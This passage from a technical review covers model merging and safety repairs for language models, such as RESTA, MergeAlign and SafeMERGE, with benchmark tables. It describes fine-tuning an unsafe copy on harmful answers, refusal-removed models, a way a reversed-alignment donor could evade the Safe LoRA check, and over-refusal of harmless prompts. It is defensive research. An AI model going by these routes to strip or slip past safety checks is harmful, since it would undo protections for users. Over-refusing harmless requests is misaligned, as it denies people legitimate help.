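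Polishing also raised the share of blind comparisons in which human raters preferred the merged model's answers to GPT-4o's, from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. People who merge public models usually stop after the merge, but even a short round of SFT could help. Cohere found that a few steps at a tenth to a twentieth of the normal learning rate brought many scores up to the experts' level or beyond.

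### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Cohere did not compare its merged model with one trained on all the data at once. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, made this comparison on a smaller scale. They divided ten preference datasets into five groups by whether the labels concerned helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, or helpfulness combined with one of the other two. They then used DPO to train one donor per group from each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

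They merged each set of five models using 12 existing methods and their own new method, RESM. For comparison, they also trained single models on a mixture of the data, chosen by rules of thumb, by a reward model's scores, or with Hummer, a measure of how much preference datasets conflict.

Eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation measured helpfulness, and HaluEval-Wild, a test for invented facts, measured honesty. The harmlessness score averages the scores on SALAD-Bench, which tests safety on harmful prompts, and OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal. Higher scores are better on every test. The last column of the table averages the percentage gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the original model.

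| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Helpfulness | Honesty | SALAD-Bench | OR-Bench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Data mixture, rules of thumb | 59.7 | 54.7 | 92.1 | 35.4 | 3.9% |
| Data mixture, Hummer | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| Rewarded Soups | 59.9 | 57.6 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 9.6% |
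| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5% |
| DELLA with TIES | 58.0 | 54.0 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 11.1% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data, but the result depends on the mixture used for comparison. For both Llama and Mistral, nine of the 12 existing merging methods had a higher average gain than the rule-of-thumb mixture, and nine had a lower average gain than the Hummer mixture. The gains were much smaller on Mistral than on Llama. On Mistral, the Hummer mixture gained 1.5%, and the existing merging methods gained between −0.3% and 2.5%.

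TSVM was the only existing merging method to beat the Hummer mixture on both models. It uses singular value decomposition in each layer, which breaks a matrix of weight changes into simpler patterns ranked by strength. It keeps the strongest patterns from each donor and adjusts them so that different donors' patterns are perpendicular and interfere less. RESM also gives each donor a weight in each layer, based on the donor's share of unusually large changes, and varies how many patterns it keeps from layer to layer. RESM had the highest average gain on both models, though its inventors ran the comparison.

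However, the average gain is a poor guide to safety. With TSVM, the Llama merge's harmlessness score rose by 33%, which accounts for most of its average gain. All of that rise came from fewer refusals of harmless prompts, while the SALAD-Bench score fell from 91.2 to 89.4. With SALAD-Bench as the only harmlessness measure, the average gain is 1.3% for TSVM, 2.5% for the Hummer mixture and 3.3% for plain averaging, which nearly reverses the models' ranking. Reducing refusals of harmless prompts was valuable for the original Llama because it refused them so often, but someone whose model already answers most of them would want to look at the two scores separately.

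The Mistral merges show a different trade-off. All 12 existing methods raised the SALAD-Bench score from 78.1 to between 80.1 and 84.4, but lowered the honesty score from 62.2 before training to between 56.1 and 61.8. The honesty score was 62.1 with the Hummer mixture. The donor trained only for honesty scored 65.2, and the merges lost that gain.

Yang and colleagues also report that training for helpfulness improves all three qualities, while training for honesty reduces harmlessness and vice versa. The separate scores do not fully support this either. Honesty training made both models safer on SALAD-Bench, and it lowered their harmlessness scores only because they refused harmless prompts more often. Helpfulness training lowered both models' SALAD-Bench scores and made Mistral less honest.

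A more recent comparison is less favorable to merging. *CoMerge* (2026) reports scores for safety, instruction following, mathematics, coding and multilingual skills, the same five fields as MergeBench. The scores appear to be relative to a specialist model in each field, with 1 as the specialist's level. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model called Full-DPO, presumably trained with DPO on all the data, averaged 0.962, while four merging methods (plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE) averaged between 0.938 and 0.960. On Gemma-2-2B, Full-DPO averaged 0.930, and the same four methods averaged between 0.906 and 0.923.

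These merges preserved safety well. The four methods scored 0.962 to 0.973 on Llama, just below Full-DPO's 0.978, and 0.897 to 0.916 on Gemma, slightly above Full-DPO's 0.887. The choice between merging and training on mixed data therefore seems to depend more on cost and access to the data than on any consistent difference in quality.

### When refusing overwrites judging

Two donors can both be trained for safety and still learn incompatible behaviors. Choudhary and colleagues merged a donor trained to grade harm with one trained to refuse, and investigated why the merged models lost the grading. They had trained both donors from Gemma-3-1B-IT, updating all the weights and using the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The grading donor learned its four grades of harm from about 9,000 examples in CARES, a medical dataset, and the refusing donor learned from 262,000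 examples in WildJailbreak. They merged the two in equal shares with four methods.

They later repeated the experiment with a refusing donor trained on only 9,000 examples. The table gives the results of both runs in percent. "Refused" is the share of disguised harmful requests that the model refused, and "harmless answered" is the share of harmless prompts that it did not refuse.

| Model | Grades correct | Refused | Harmless answered | Grades correct, rerun | Refused, rerun | Harmless answered, rerun |
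|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 | – | – | – |
| Grading donor | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing donor | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 0.4 | 77.0 | 69.1 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

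In the first run, the two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, or an angle of about 89 degrees. The refusing donor's vector was four to five times as long as the grading donor's. Its length in each layer was between 0.84 and 1.41, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading donor's. The team attributes this difference largely to the refusing donor having 29 times as many training examples.

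This difference explains the TIES results well, because TIES resolves sign conflicts in favor of the larger update. It chose the refusing donor's sign in 73.5% of the conflicts between the two donors. DARE with TIES uses the same sign rule.

Size explains less about the linear average. If τ(g) is the grading update and τ(r) the refusal update, the merge adds

0.5τ(g) + 0.5τ(r)

to the starting model. Half of the grading update is still there, however large the refusal update is. The two are almost perpendicular, so they don't cancel either. The grading may have disappeared because half an update was too weak to produce it, or because the stronger habit of refusing took over the answers. A simple control would separate these explanations, by adding half of the grading update to the starting model without any refusal update. If that model can grade prompts, the refusal update is to blame.

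The accuracy figures may also overstate what the merged models lost. The merges scored far below the 25% expected from random guessing. The starting model scored only 0.3%, presumably because it rarely answers with a grade. A merge that replies "I can't help with that" gets no credit, even if its internal activations still separate mild harm from serious harm. Comparing the probabilities that a merged model assigns to the four grades would show whether it can still judge severity when it doesn't answer with a grade.

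The rerun with 9,000 examples was meant to separate the effect of update size from other causes. In the rerun, only 0.002% of the refusing donor's weights changed by more than 0.002, down from 0.10%. Grading still did not recover with linear averaging, SLERP or TIES, so Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation for these methods.

DARE with TIES reversed the outcome. Its merge graded better than any other, but at 20.0% correct it was still worse than guessing. It also lost most of its refusals and was almost identical to the starting model on the other two measures, refusing 29.2% of the harmful requests compared with the starting model's 28.7%. Neither donor's skill really survived. Repeating this merge with several random seeds would show how much of the reversal was due to chance.

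The team treats the rerun as causal evidence that the size of the updates matters. The rerun supports this for DARE with TIES, but it has a flaw that the team acknowledges. The new refusing donor was weaker on its own, refusing 77.0% of the harmful requests compared with 88.0% for the original, so its merges may have refused less because the donor had learned less, not because its update was smaller. Having fewer large changes also doesn't guarantee that the two task vectors were equally long in the rerun. A better test would keep the fully trained donors and rescale their task vectors to the same length, which the team leaves to future work.

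They also looked for the damage in the attention heads, which carry information between token positions. For each model, they used a search program to find the smallest set of heads that preserved performance when the outputs of the other heads were replaced with their averages. The grading donor needed 76 of the model's 104 heads and the refusing donor 63, with 46 in common. The merges still depended on 49% to 65% of the heads that the grading donor needed, yet none could grade. Evidently, a head can remain important after merging even if its merged weights no longer do the same job. A merge's behavior therefore still needs testing, even if it has preserved the right parts of the model.

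The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often, because it tested only one pair of donors and one model with a billion weights, merged in equal shares. Larger models may have more room for both skills, as Cohere's results suggest, and unequal shares might have preserved more of the grading.

### Checking the balance before and after

The size of each donor's update is easy to check before merging. One subtracts the same reference model from every donor and computes the length of the difference in each layer:

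‖τ‖ = √(τ₁² + τ₂² + … + τₙ²)

Suppose two donors' weight changes have lengths of 1.2 and 0.3 in a typical layer. With equal mixing weights of 0.5, their contributions have lengths of 0.6 and 0.15. Mixing weights of 0.25 and 1.0 would make both contributions 0.3. With TIES, the scaling has to come before the sign election.

Scaling the updates to equal length is only a starting point, since a long update may need most of its length to work. In the example, the larger update keeps a quarter of its strength, which could be too little to preserve refusals. This merge is worth testing alongside one with equal mixing weights and a few in between.

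The number of training examples is a worse guide to the mixing weight for donors like these. Morrison and colleagues' rule sets the weight in proportion to that number, which worked for adding skills to a general model. Here, it would give the refusing donor 29 times the weight of the grading donor, whose update is already much smaller.

Tests of the merged model should cover judgment as well as refusals. For a medical assistant, one could write sets of related requests, such as questions about the safe daily dose of a painkiller and the signs of an overdose, and a request for a lethal dose that would go unnoticed. A model with good judgment answers the first two and refuses the last, while a merged model that has only learned to refuse may decline all three. If the merged model has to output grades or labels, it helps to count refusals separately from wrong grades, because the two problems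 need different repairs.

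## Adding alignment back as a weight difference

When tests show that fine-tuning or merging has removed a model's refusals, its developer can try to restore them with the same arithmetic used in merging. The developer takes a weight difference from a related aligned model and applies it across the whole damaged model, without retraining it. Published methods differ mainly in which models they use to calculate the difference.

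### RESTA: adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". They assume that fine-tuning an aligned model makes a useful change and also pushes the model in the opposite direction to a safety vector. If A is the aligned model, t the useful change and v the safety vector, the fine-tuned model is

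F = A + t − kv

where k is a positive number that measures the damage. RESTA adds some of the vector back:

F + γv = A + t − (k − γ)v

When γ equals k, adding γv cancels the damage and leaves the useful change intact. In practice k is unknown, so γ has to be tuned. For example, if the first coordinate again stands for alignment and the second for the skill, with v = (1, 0) and a fine-tuning change of (−0.4, 1), then k is 0.4. Adding 0.5v turns the change into (0.1, 1), which slightly overshoots the aligned model and might make it refuse harmless requests.

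The safety vector should come from two models that differ in safety and little else. An aligned model minus its pretrained version doesn't qualify, because alignment training also makes a model more helpful. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore made an unsafe copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat:

1. They fine-tuned the chat model on English Alpaca and had it answer CatQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories.
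2. They sampled 100 questions to which GPT-4 had judged the model's answer unsafe.
3. They fine-tuned the original chat model on harmful questions and answers from that sample.
4. They subtracted the resulting unsafe model from the original.

They made one vector for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning, and used each with γ = 0.5 for every task. The tasks were following instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, writing code, and solving school mathematics problems. The table gives harmful-response rates in percent, averaged over the five fine-tuned models.

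| Test set | Original model | LoRA | LoRA, RESTA | LoRA, RESTA with DARE | Full | Full, RESTA | Full, RESTA with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5 | 29.7 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 16.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| DangerousQA | 1.5 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

For full fine-tuning on the last two sets, these figures are averages of the published task figures, and they differ from the averages given in the paper. The paper's headline results exclude CatQA and show a fall from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning.

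Leaving CatQA out is sensible, because the safety vector came from 100 of its questions. That overlap doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though, since after LoRA fine-tuning RESTA removed about three fifths of the harmful answers on CatQA and around two thirds on the other three sets.

For the DARE columns, the team first dropped 30% of the entries in the fine-tuning change and rescaled the rest. They hoped this would remove some of the entries pointing against safety and leave more room for the safety vector. They acknowledged that rescaling might cancel the benefit, and DARE does leave the average change as it was. DARE lowered the rates by about one point after LoRA and had no consistent effect after full fine-tuning.

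RESTA restored less safety in other languages. On a Vietnamese version of CatQA, the Chinese and English models trained with LoRA answered an average of 53.6% of the questions before RESTA and 27.4% after it. The original chat model answered 10.2%.

RESTA lowered task scores only slightly, by an average of 2.4% after LoRA and 0.5% after full fine-tuning. The largest loss was in coding after LoRA, where the model solved 24 of HumanEval's 164 problems instead of 26. In a test on the Chinese model, task performance stayed close to its original level up to γ = 1, by which point safety had reached the level of the original Llama-2.

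These results are stronger evidence that the repair works than that the assumption behind it is true. A vector that encourages refusals could make a model safer even if fine-tuning had damaged its refusals in a different way. A more direct test would measure how far the fine-tuning change points against v. In *SafeTune*, a library of methods for repairing fine-tuned models, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) cite work that found that safety and capability changes are not linearly separable. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that the vector from harmful fine-tuning includes a component that impairs general tasks, which their method, LSSF, tries to leave out.

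An outside test of RESTA gave mixed results. *EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that RESTA cut the share of unsafe answers from 80.2% to 2.0% for a coding model and from 47.1% to 4.2% for a mathematics model, but raised it from 8.3% to 23.3% for a medical model. Wu and colleagues were presenting a competing method, so they had no particular reason to tune RESTA well. Still, their medical model was already fairly safe, and adding a fixed amount of the vector made it less safe, so it makes sense to test several values of γ, including zero.

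### Averaging a model with its aligned parent

A simpler repair needs no safety vector. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tune an aligned model A on a task and then average the result F with A:

(1 − λ)A + λF = A + λ(F − A)

The right-hand side shows that this only shrinks the fine-tuning change. With a LoRA, multiplying the product of the learned matrices by λ before adding it to the original weights gives the same model, so trying another value of λ takes almost no work.

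In the notation used for RESTA, the average is A + λt − λkv. Averaging shrinks both the damage and the useful change, whereas RESTA tries to remove only the damage. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 0.5 turns the change (−0.4, 1) into (−0.2, 0.5). Averaging therefore works only if the smaller change keeps more of the skill than of the damage.

In these experiments it usually did. The team used LoRA to fine-tune three aligned models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It) on four tasks:

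- step-by-step reasoning, with training examples from Flan V2 and a test on the public benchmark BIG-Bench Hard
- medical advice, with 10,000 conversations between patients and doctors
- code, tested on HumanEval
- tool use, which means writing correct calls to other programs

They tried λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and kept the value with the best task score on validation data. The table shows the selected merges for the two larger models, averaged over three training runs. Task scores are out of 100, and the harmful-response rates are for HEx-PHI. Before fine-tuning, those rates were 1.2% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen.

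| Model and task | Task score, aligned | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama, medical | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Llama, code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama, tool use | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 24.2 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 17.9% | 12.3% |
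| Qwen, medical | 52.7 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen, code | 85.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen, tool use | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Merging raised the task score in nine of the 12 combinations of model and task, including those with Gemma. The medical and tool-use scores measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, and the scores don't show whether the medical advice is correct.

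Llama gained a lot of safety and Qwen much less. Fine-tuning had hardly reduced Qwen's safety on three of the tasks, and a model averaged with a parent that answers 9.1% of the prompts can't be expected to answer far fewer than that. On tool use, the fine-tuned Qwen model was slightly safer than its parent, and merging removed this advantage.

Besides refusals, merging restored Llama's ability to follow precise instructions almost to its original level. Fine-tuning had weakened this ability, especially in the reasoning and medical models. By contrast, the usual ways of restraining fine-tuning were unreliable. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the Llama reasoning model answered 36.0% of the HEx-PHI prompts.

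Selecting λ by task score alone leaves safety partly to chance. Farn and colleagues also merged Llama's medical model with SLERP, and the selected merge answered 24.3% of the HEx-PHI prompts, compared with 4.1% for the linear average. The SLERP merge's task score was 57.9, half a point higher. SLERP and averaging are nearly identical for models this closely related, so the safety gap probably arose because a larger λ scored best on the validation data for SLERP. A safety test at each λ would have shown that the small gain in task score came with a large loss of safety.

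### MergeAlign: a domain vector plus an alignment vector

Averaging with the aligned parent restores refusals only in a model that descends from it. Many specialist models come straight from a pretrained model, and averaging one of these with an aligned model dilutes the alignment vector. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, avoid this with MergeAlign. They subtract the shared pretrained model P from both the domain model D and the aligned model A, and add both differences to P:

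merged = P + (D − P) + (A − P)

This is task arithmetic with both mixing weights set to 1, which is the same as adding the full alignment vector to the domain model. Unlike RESTA's safety vector, the alignment vector includes whatever the model learned during alignment about following instructions and being helpful, which helps if the domain model never had such training.

The team used medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B, which other researchers had trained further on text from those fields combined with instructions. The alignment vector came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To test safety, the team gave each model 3,021 BeaverTails prompts and 659 "red-team" prompts, which people had written while trying to get harmful answers from earlier models. Automatic judges scored the answers.

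The comparison also includes domain models preference-trained with either DPO or ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), a related method that doesn't need a frozen reference model. SLERP here uses shares that vary by layer. All figures are percentages, and each domain score is the average of five tests.

| Model | Medical score | Safe, BeaverTails | Safe, red-team | Financial score | Safe, BeaverTails | Safe, red-team |
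|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain model | 61.4 | 67.8 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 |
| Aligned model | 58.1 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Domain model, DPO | 59.5 | 68.5 | 39.6 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 35.1 |
| Domain model, ORPO | 59.8 | 81.5 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 83.7 | 49.6 |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 95.5 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 96.3 | 92.4 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 99.7 | 97.9 |

MergeAlign matched the aligned model's safety and stayed within half a point of the domain models' average scores. The red-team figures are more informative than the BeaverTails figures because the unaligned pretrained Llama already gave safe answers to 70.9% of the BeaverTails prompts, but to only 22.6% of the red-team prompts.

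Thakkar and colleagues suggest that SLERP did worse on safety because interpolating all the weights causes interference. A simpler explanation is that SLERP between two such models gives each one a share, so it keeps only part of the alignment vector, while MergeAlign keeps all of it. MergeAlign also gave worse results when they tested it with mixing weights below 1. This is fairly good evidence that diluting the alignment vector can reduce safety, and it strengthens the suspicion that dilution caused some of the losses Hammoud and colleagues found.

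The preference training was a weak baseline. It used 7,000 examples from HH-RLHF, an older dataset that mixes comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, and it changed the models only through LoRA. DPO even made the financial model less safe. Training all the medical model's weights with ORPO raised its safety on BeaverTails to 89.6% but lowered its medical score to 58.6. Using better data with LoRA raised safety to 86.1% and left the medical score at 60.3.

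MergeAlign, by contrast, reuses all of Meta's alignment training, which involved far more than 7,000 examples. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes such methods in general as relocating alignment that a post-trained model already has. The experiment compares reusing extensive alignment training with doing a small amount of new training, so it can't show that merging beats preference training of equal quality.

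### How safety and skill change with the aligned share

Thakkar and colleagues also merged the medical pair using SLERP with fixed shares. Together with results from the two unmerged models, these runs show how each score changes as the aligned model's share grows. The safety figures appear to be for the red-team prompts.

| Aligned model's share | Medical score | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4% | 29.7% |
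| 0.3 | 62.1% | 79.4% |
| 0.7 | 61.7% | 88.5% |
| 1 | 58.1% | 98.8% |

The first 30% of the aligned model raised safety by 50 points, or 72% of the gap between the two models, without lowering the medical score. If safety had risen in proportion to the share, the model at 0.3 would have given only 50.5% safe answers. Going from 0.3 to 0.7 raised safety by another nine points and lowered the medical score by about half a point. The last step raised safety by ten more points and lowered the medical score by 3.6.

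A small share can be worthwhile, but it doesn't make the merge as safe as the aligned model. At 0.7, the merge still gave unsafe answers to 11.5% of the prompts, compared with 1.2% for the aligned model. MergeAlign isn't a point on this line, because giving one model's changes a larger share doesn't mean giving the other's a smaller one. It reached 98.3% safe answers with a medical score of 61.3.

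The curve is only a rough guide because it has four points from one pair of models. For a new merge, one could measure both scores at shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, then test more shares near where the task score starts to drop.

### Where the repairs fall short

MergeAlign's financial average fell by 0.4 points, but its score on ConvFinQA, a test of answering questions about financial reports, dropped from 74.4 to 67.6. A gain of almost nine points on another test more than offset this drop in the average, though the score on a third test also fell by about five points. The small change in the average is therefore good enough evidence for someone who wants a general financial assistant, but poor evidence for someone who needs a model to read reports.

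Some specialist models get worse when the alignment difference is added. When Thakkar and colleagues applied MergeAlign to Qwen2.5 models, the coding model became safer with little loss of skill, but the mathematics model became both worse at mathematics and less safe. They suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Applying DARE first, with half of the entries dropped, improved both scores but didn't solve the problem. Merging only selected layers is one way to limit such damage, and Djuhera et al. (2025) claim in *SafeMERGE* that it gives better results than simpler repairs.

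The evidence has a more serious gap on over-refusal, because none of the three experiments included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In one of Thakkar and colleagues' examples, a domain model was asked how to make a walkway slippery. It listed ways to do it, but after MergeAlign it warned that slippery walkways are dangerous. The judge would count that as an improvement, but a person who tests non-slip shoes might have a good reason to ask.

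These methods borrow from a model whose over-refusal can be measured, which partly answers this concern. If the aligned parent answers nearly all harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, averaging with it should carry little risk of over-refusal. This is less certain for RESTA, because γ can overshoot. In SafeTune, Seth and colleagues report refusals of 1,000 harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench separately from the average refusal rate on harmful prompts, so that a model gets no credit for refusing everything.

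All three papers also rely on fixed prompts. Farn and colleagues defend this choice by saying that they were studying what ordinary fine-tuning destroys, not resistance to attack. This is reasonable for their question, but fixed prompts don't test whether a model still refuses when a user rewords a refused request. Wu and colleagues report that EnchTable, which also adds a safety vector, withstood jailbreak prompts, including ones that an attacker adapts to the model. That is encouraging for the general approach, but it doesn't show that other methods would withstand adaptive attacks.

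Finally, every repair depends on having the right relatives.

| Method | Models needed besides the one to repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA | An aligned model and an unsafe version of it | γ too small or too large |
| Averaging with the parent | The aligned model that the fine-tuning started from | Loss of skill at small λ |
| MergeAlign | The shared pretrained model and an aligned model made from it | Conflict between the two full-strength changes |

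RESTA's unsafe model took only 100 examples to make, but nobody should publish one. A copy of the same aligned model with refusal removed might work instead, though anyone who tries this should test the resulting vector before relying on it. The other two methods need no harmful data. Thakkar and colleagues point out that all large pretrained models now have an instruction-tuned version, although one that refuses poorly can add little safety. Safe LoRA, a related method that restricts which changes a LoRA can make, also needs both an aligned model and its pretrained version, and developers don't always release the pretrained version.

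### Repeating preference training after the merge

The straightforward alternative is to align the merged model again. The developer builds preference pairs from its answers to harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, then runs DPO on them. Because the answers come from the merged model, the training targets that model's own mistakes. It can also teach behavior that no available related model has, which adding a weight difference cannot do. The work ranges from a single DPO run on 468 harmful instructions, as in Gallego's experiment, to the several rounds of training Cohere used to polish Command A.

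The most visible difference between merging and training is computing time. Thakkar and colleagues' merges took three to four minutes on one A100 GPU. Their preference training, on the same kind of GPU, made three passes through 7,000 examples, or 1,750 weight updates at their batch size of 12. Seth and colleagues say that a weight repair generally takes seconds, while retraining with safety constraints takes hours. Such retraining also replaces the original fine-tuning, so it requires the donor model's training data, which people who merge public models rarely have. Running DPO on the finished merge doesn't require that data.

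A model of this size needs only a few hours on one GPU, and good data is probably harder to get. Farn and colleagues note that developers rarely release the safety data behind their aligned models, and that substitutes written by other models may be worse. Poor data can do harm, as the DPO run on the financial model showed. A second round of safety training can also go too far. Further fine-tuning by Morrison and colleagues led to heavy over-refusal, although they used no preference pairs to reward helpful answers.

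Adding a weight difference takes minutes, so it is usually worth trying first when the right related models are available. If the repaired model still fails on some kinds of request, its wrong answers can be used as the rejected responses in preference pairs for a short DPO run. The training data should also include harmless prompts and examples from the donor's field to preserve the model's skill.

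## Limiting a merge to particular layers or directions

Adding a weight difference to every layer also changes layers whose effect on refusals was fine, which can make the model less capable. A more selective repair is to identify the part of an update that disturbs safety and change only that part, which may be a group of layers, some directions within each layer, or individual weights.

Most of these methods use a safety subspace, a small set of directions in which weight changes are supposed to affect safety. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the first coordinate stands for alignment and the second for the skill, the safety subspace is the first axis. Projecting the fine-tuning change (−0.4, 1) onto this axis gives (−0.4, 0). Subtracting this projection from the change leaves (0, 1), which keeps the skill without the damage to alignment. In a real model the safety subspace is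 unknown, so each method has to estimate it, usually by comparing two models that differ in safety.

### Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE

Safe LoRA and the later SafeMERGE both repair a LoRA that someone has trained on an aligned model. Djuhera et al., who developed SafeMERGE, apply these steps to each weight matrix that the LoRA changes:

1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's. Call the difference V.
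2. Compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, which acts roughly as a projection onto the directions that alignment training changed most.
3. Multiply the LoRA's change Δ by C, and compute the cosine similarity ρ between Δ and CΔ.
4. If ρ is at least as high as a threshold τ, keep Δ as it is.
5. If ρ is lower, replace Δ with αΔ + (1 − α)Δ(safe), where Δ(safe) comes from a second LoRA trained on safe answers to harmful prompts.

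Safe LoRA uses the same test but replaces a failing Δ with CΔ, so it needs no second LoRA. Because C isn't an exact projection, this can also shrink the change. C multiplies each direction by the square of its strength in V, divided by ‖V‖. This factor can be far below 1 when the weight differences are small.

The test in step 3 can miss changes that oppose the safety direction, because reversing the sign of Δ also reverses the sign of CΔ and leaves the cosine the same. Suppose V has a single direction, the first axis. The change (−0.4, 1) has a cosine of 0.37 with its projection, so it fails at a threshold of 0.75. The change (−2, 1) removes five times as much alignment, but its cosine is 0.89, so it passes. The formula can detect only changes that are perpendicular to the safety direction, although Djuhera et al. describe the test as also catching opposed ones. A donor whose developer deliberately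 reversed its alignment could pass.

The method did well on donors trained for ordinary tasks. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DirectHarm is another set of harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

| Version | GSM8K solved | Harmful, DirectHarm | Harmful, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 73.8% | 11.3% | 7.9% |
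| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 78.2% | 28.3% | 14.7% |
| Safety data mixed into the training | 77.4% | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| RESTA | 74.2% | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| Merged with the aligned parent | 77.1% | 13.5% | 7.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9% | 15.1% | 7.1% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 6.3% |

RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the whole model, removed almost all the damage but also most of the gain in mathematics. SafeMERGE kept the gain and had the lowest harmful-response rates. The LoRA had 64 matrices, two for each of the model's 32 layers, and SafeMERGE changed 29 of them. Djuhera et al. found similar results on a biomedical task and three telecommunications tasks, and a second automatic judge ranked the methods similarly.

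SafeMERGE ended with a lower rate than the original model, so it must have done more than restore lost alignment. The extra safety data used to train the second LoRA probably explains this. Djuhera et al. trained versions of that LoRA on 100 to 2,500 examples from a public collection and kept the safest. For this model, training on 1,000 examples lowered the original's DirectHarm rate from 11.3% to 6.3% before any merging. RESTA and Safe LoRA don't use such examples of good refusals.

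The fairest comparison is therefore with mixing examples from the same collection into the mathematics training. SafeMERGE did better than this on the three newer models tested, with DirectHarm rates 2 to 6 points lower. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the two methods tied at 7.5%. SafeMERGE also has a practical advantage for people who merge public models, because they can train the safety LoRA once for each starting model and reuse it for several donors without having any donor's training data.

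It is less clear how much the choice of layers contributes. Raising τ brings more matrices into the merge, which improves safety and lowers the task score, but merging as few as eight helps a lot. Djuhera et al. also tried selecting matrices by the Euclidean distance between the change and its projection. With that selection, the Llama model solved only 42.1% of the mathematics problems and still answered 17.4% of the DirectHarm prompts. A score so far below the original model's 73.8% is hard to attribute to the choice of layers alone. A more informative control would apply the same blend to 29 matrices chosen at random.

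Djuhera et al. chose the thresholds and mixing weights on the same prompts they used for the final scores, which they describe as standard for these benchmarks. To check for overfitting, they tuned the Llama mathematics model on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, which gave nearly the same threshold and similar scores. Good settings were similar across models, with τ between about 0.6 and 0.8 and the safety LoRA's share between 10% and 40%. Within the selected layers, plain linear merging and DARE performed similarly, but TIES reduced the Llama model's mathematics score to 74.2%, losing nearly all the gain from fine-tuning.

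The evaluation excludes jailbreak attacks. Its general tests cover knowledge and following precise instructions, so they don't measure whether the safety LoRA makes the model refuse harmless requests. Because that LoRA was trained only on refusals, adding even a small share of it calls for an over-refusal test.

### SubSafe-Merge and the overlap measure

SubSafe-Merge, which Ma and colleagues propose alongside SkillSafe-Bench, needs no safety examples. It estimates a narrower subspace by comparing the aligned model with a public refusal-removed version of it:

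1. In each layer, subtract the refusal-removed weights from the aligned weights to get a safety vector.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the vector's strongest output directions. Ma and colleagues keep eight, and these form the safety subspace.
3. Project each donor's task vector onto the subspace and subtract the result.
4. Multiply what remains by the mixing weight and add it to the starting model.

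If P is the projection, the merge for one donor is θ + λ(τ − Pτ), where τ is the task vector. The projection also gives a measure of how much of an update lies inside the subspace:

overlap = ‖Pτ‖² / ‖τ‖²

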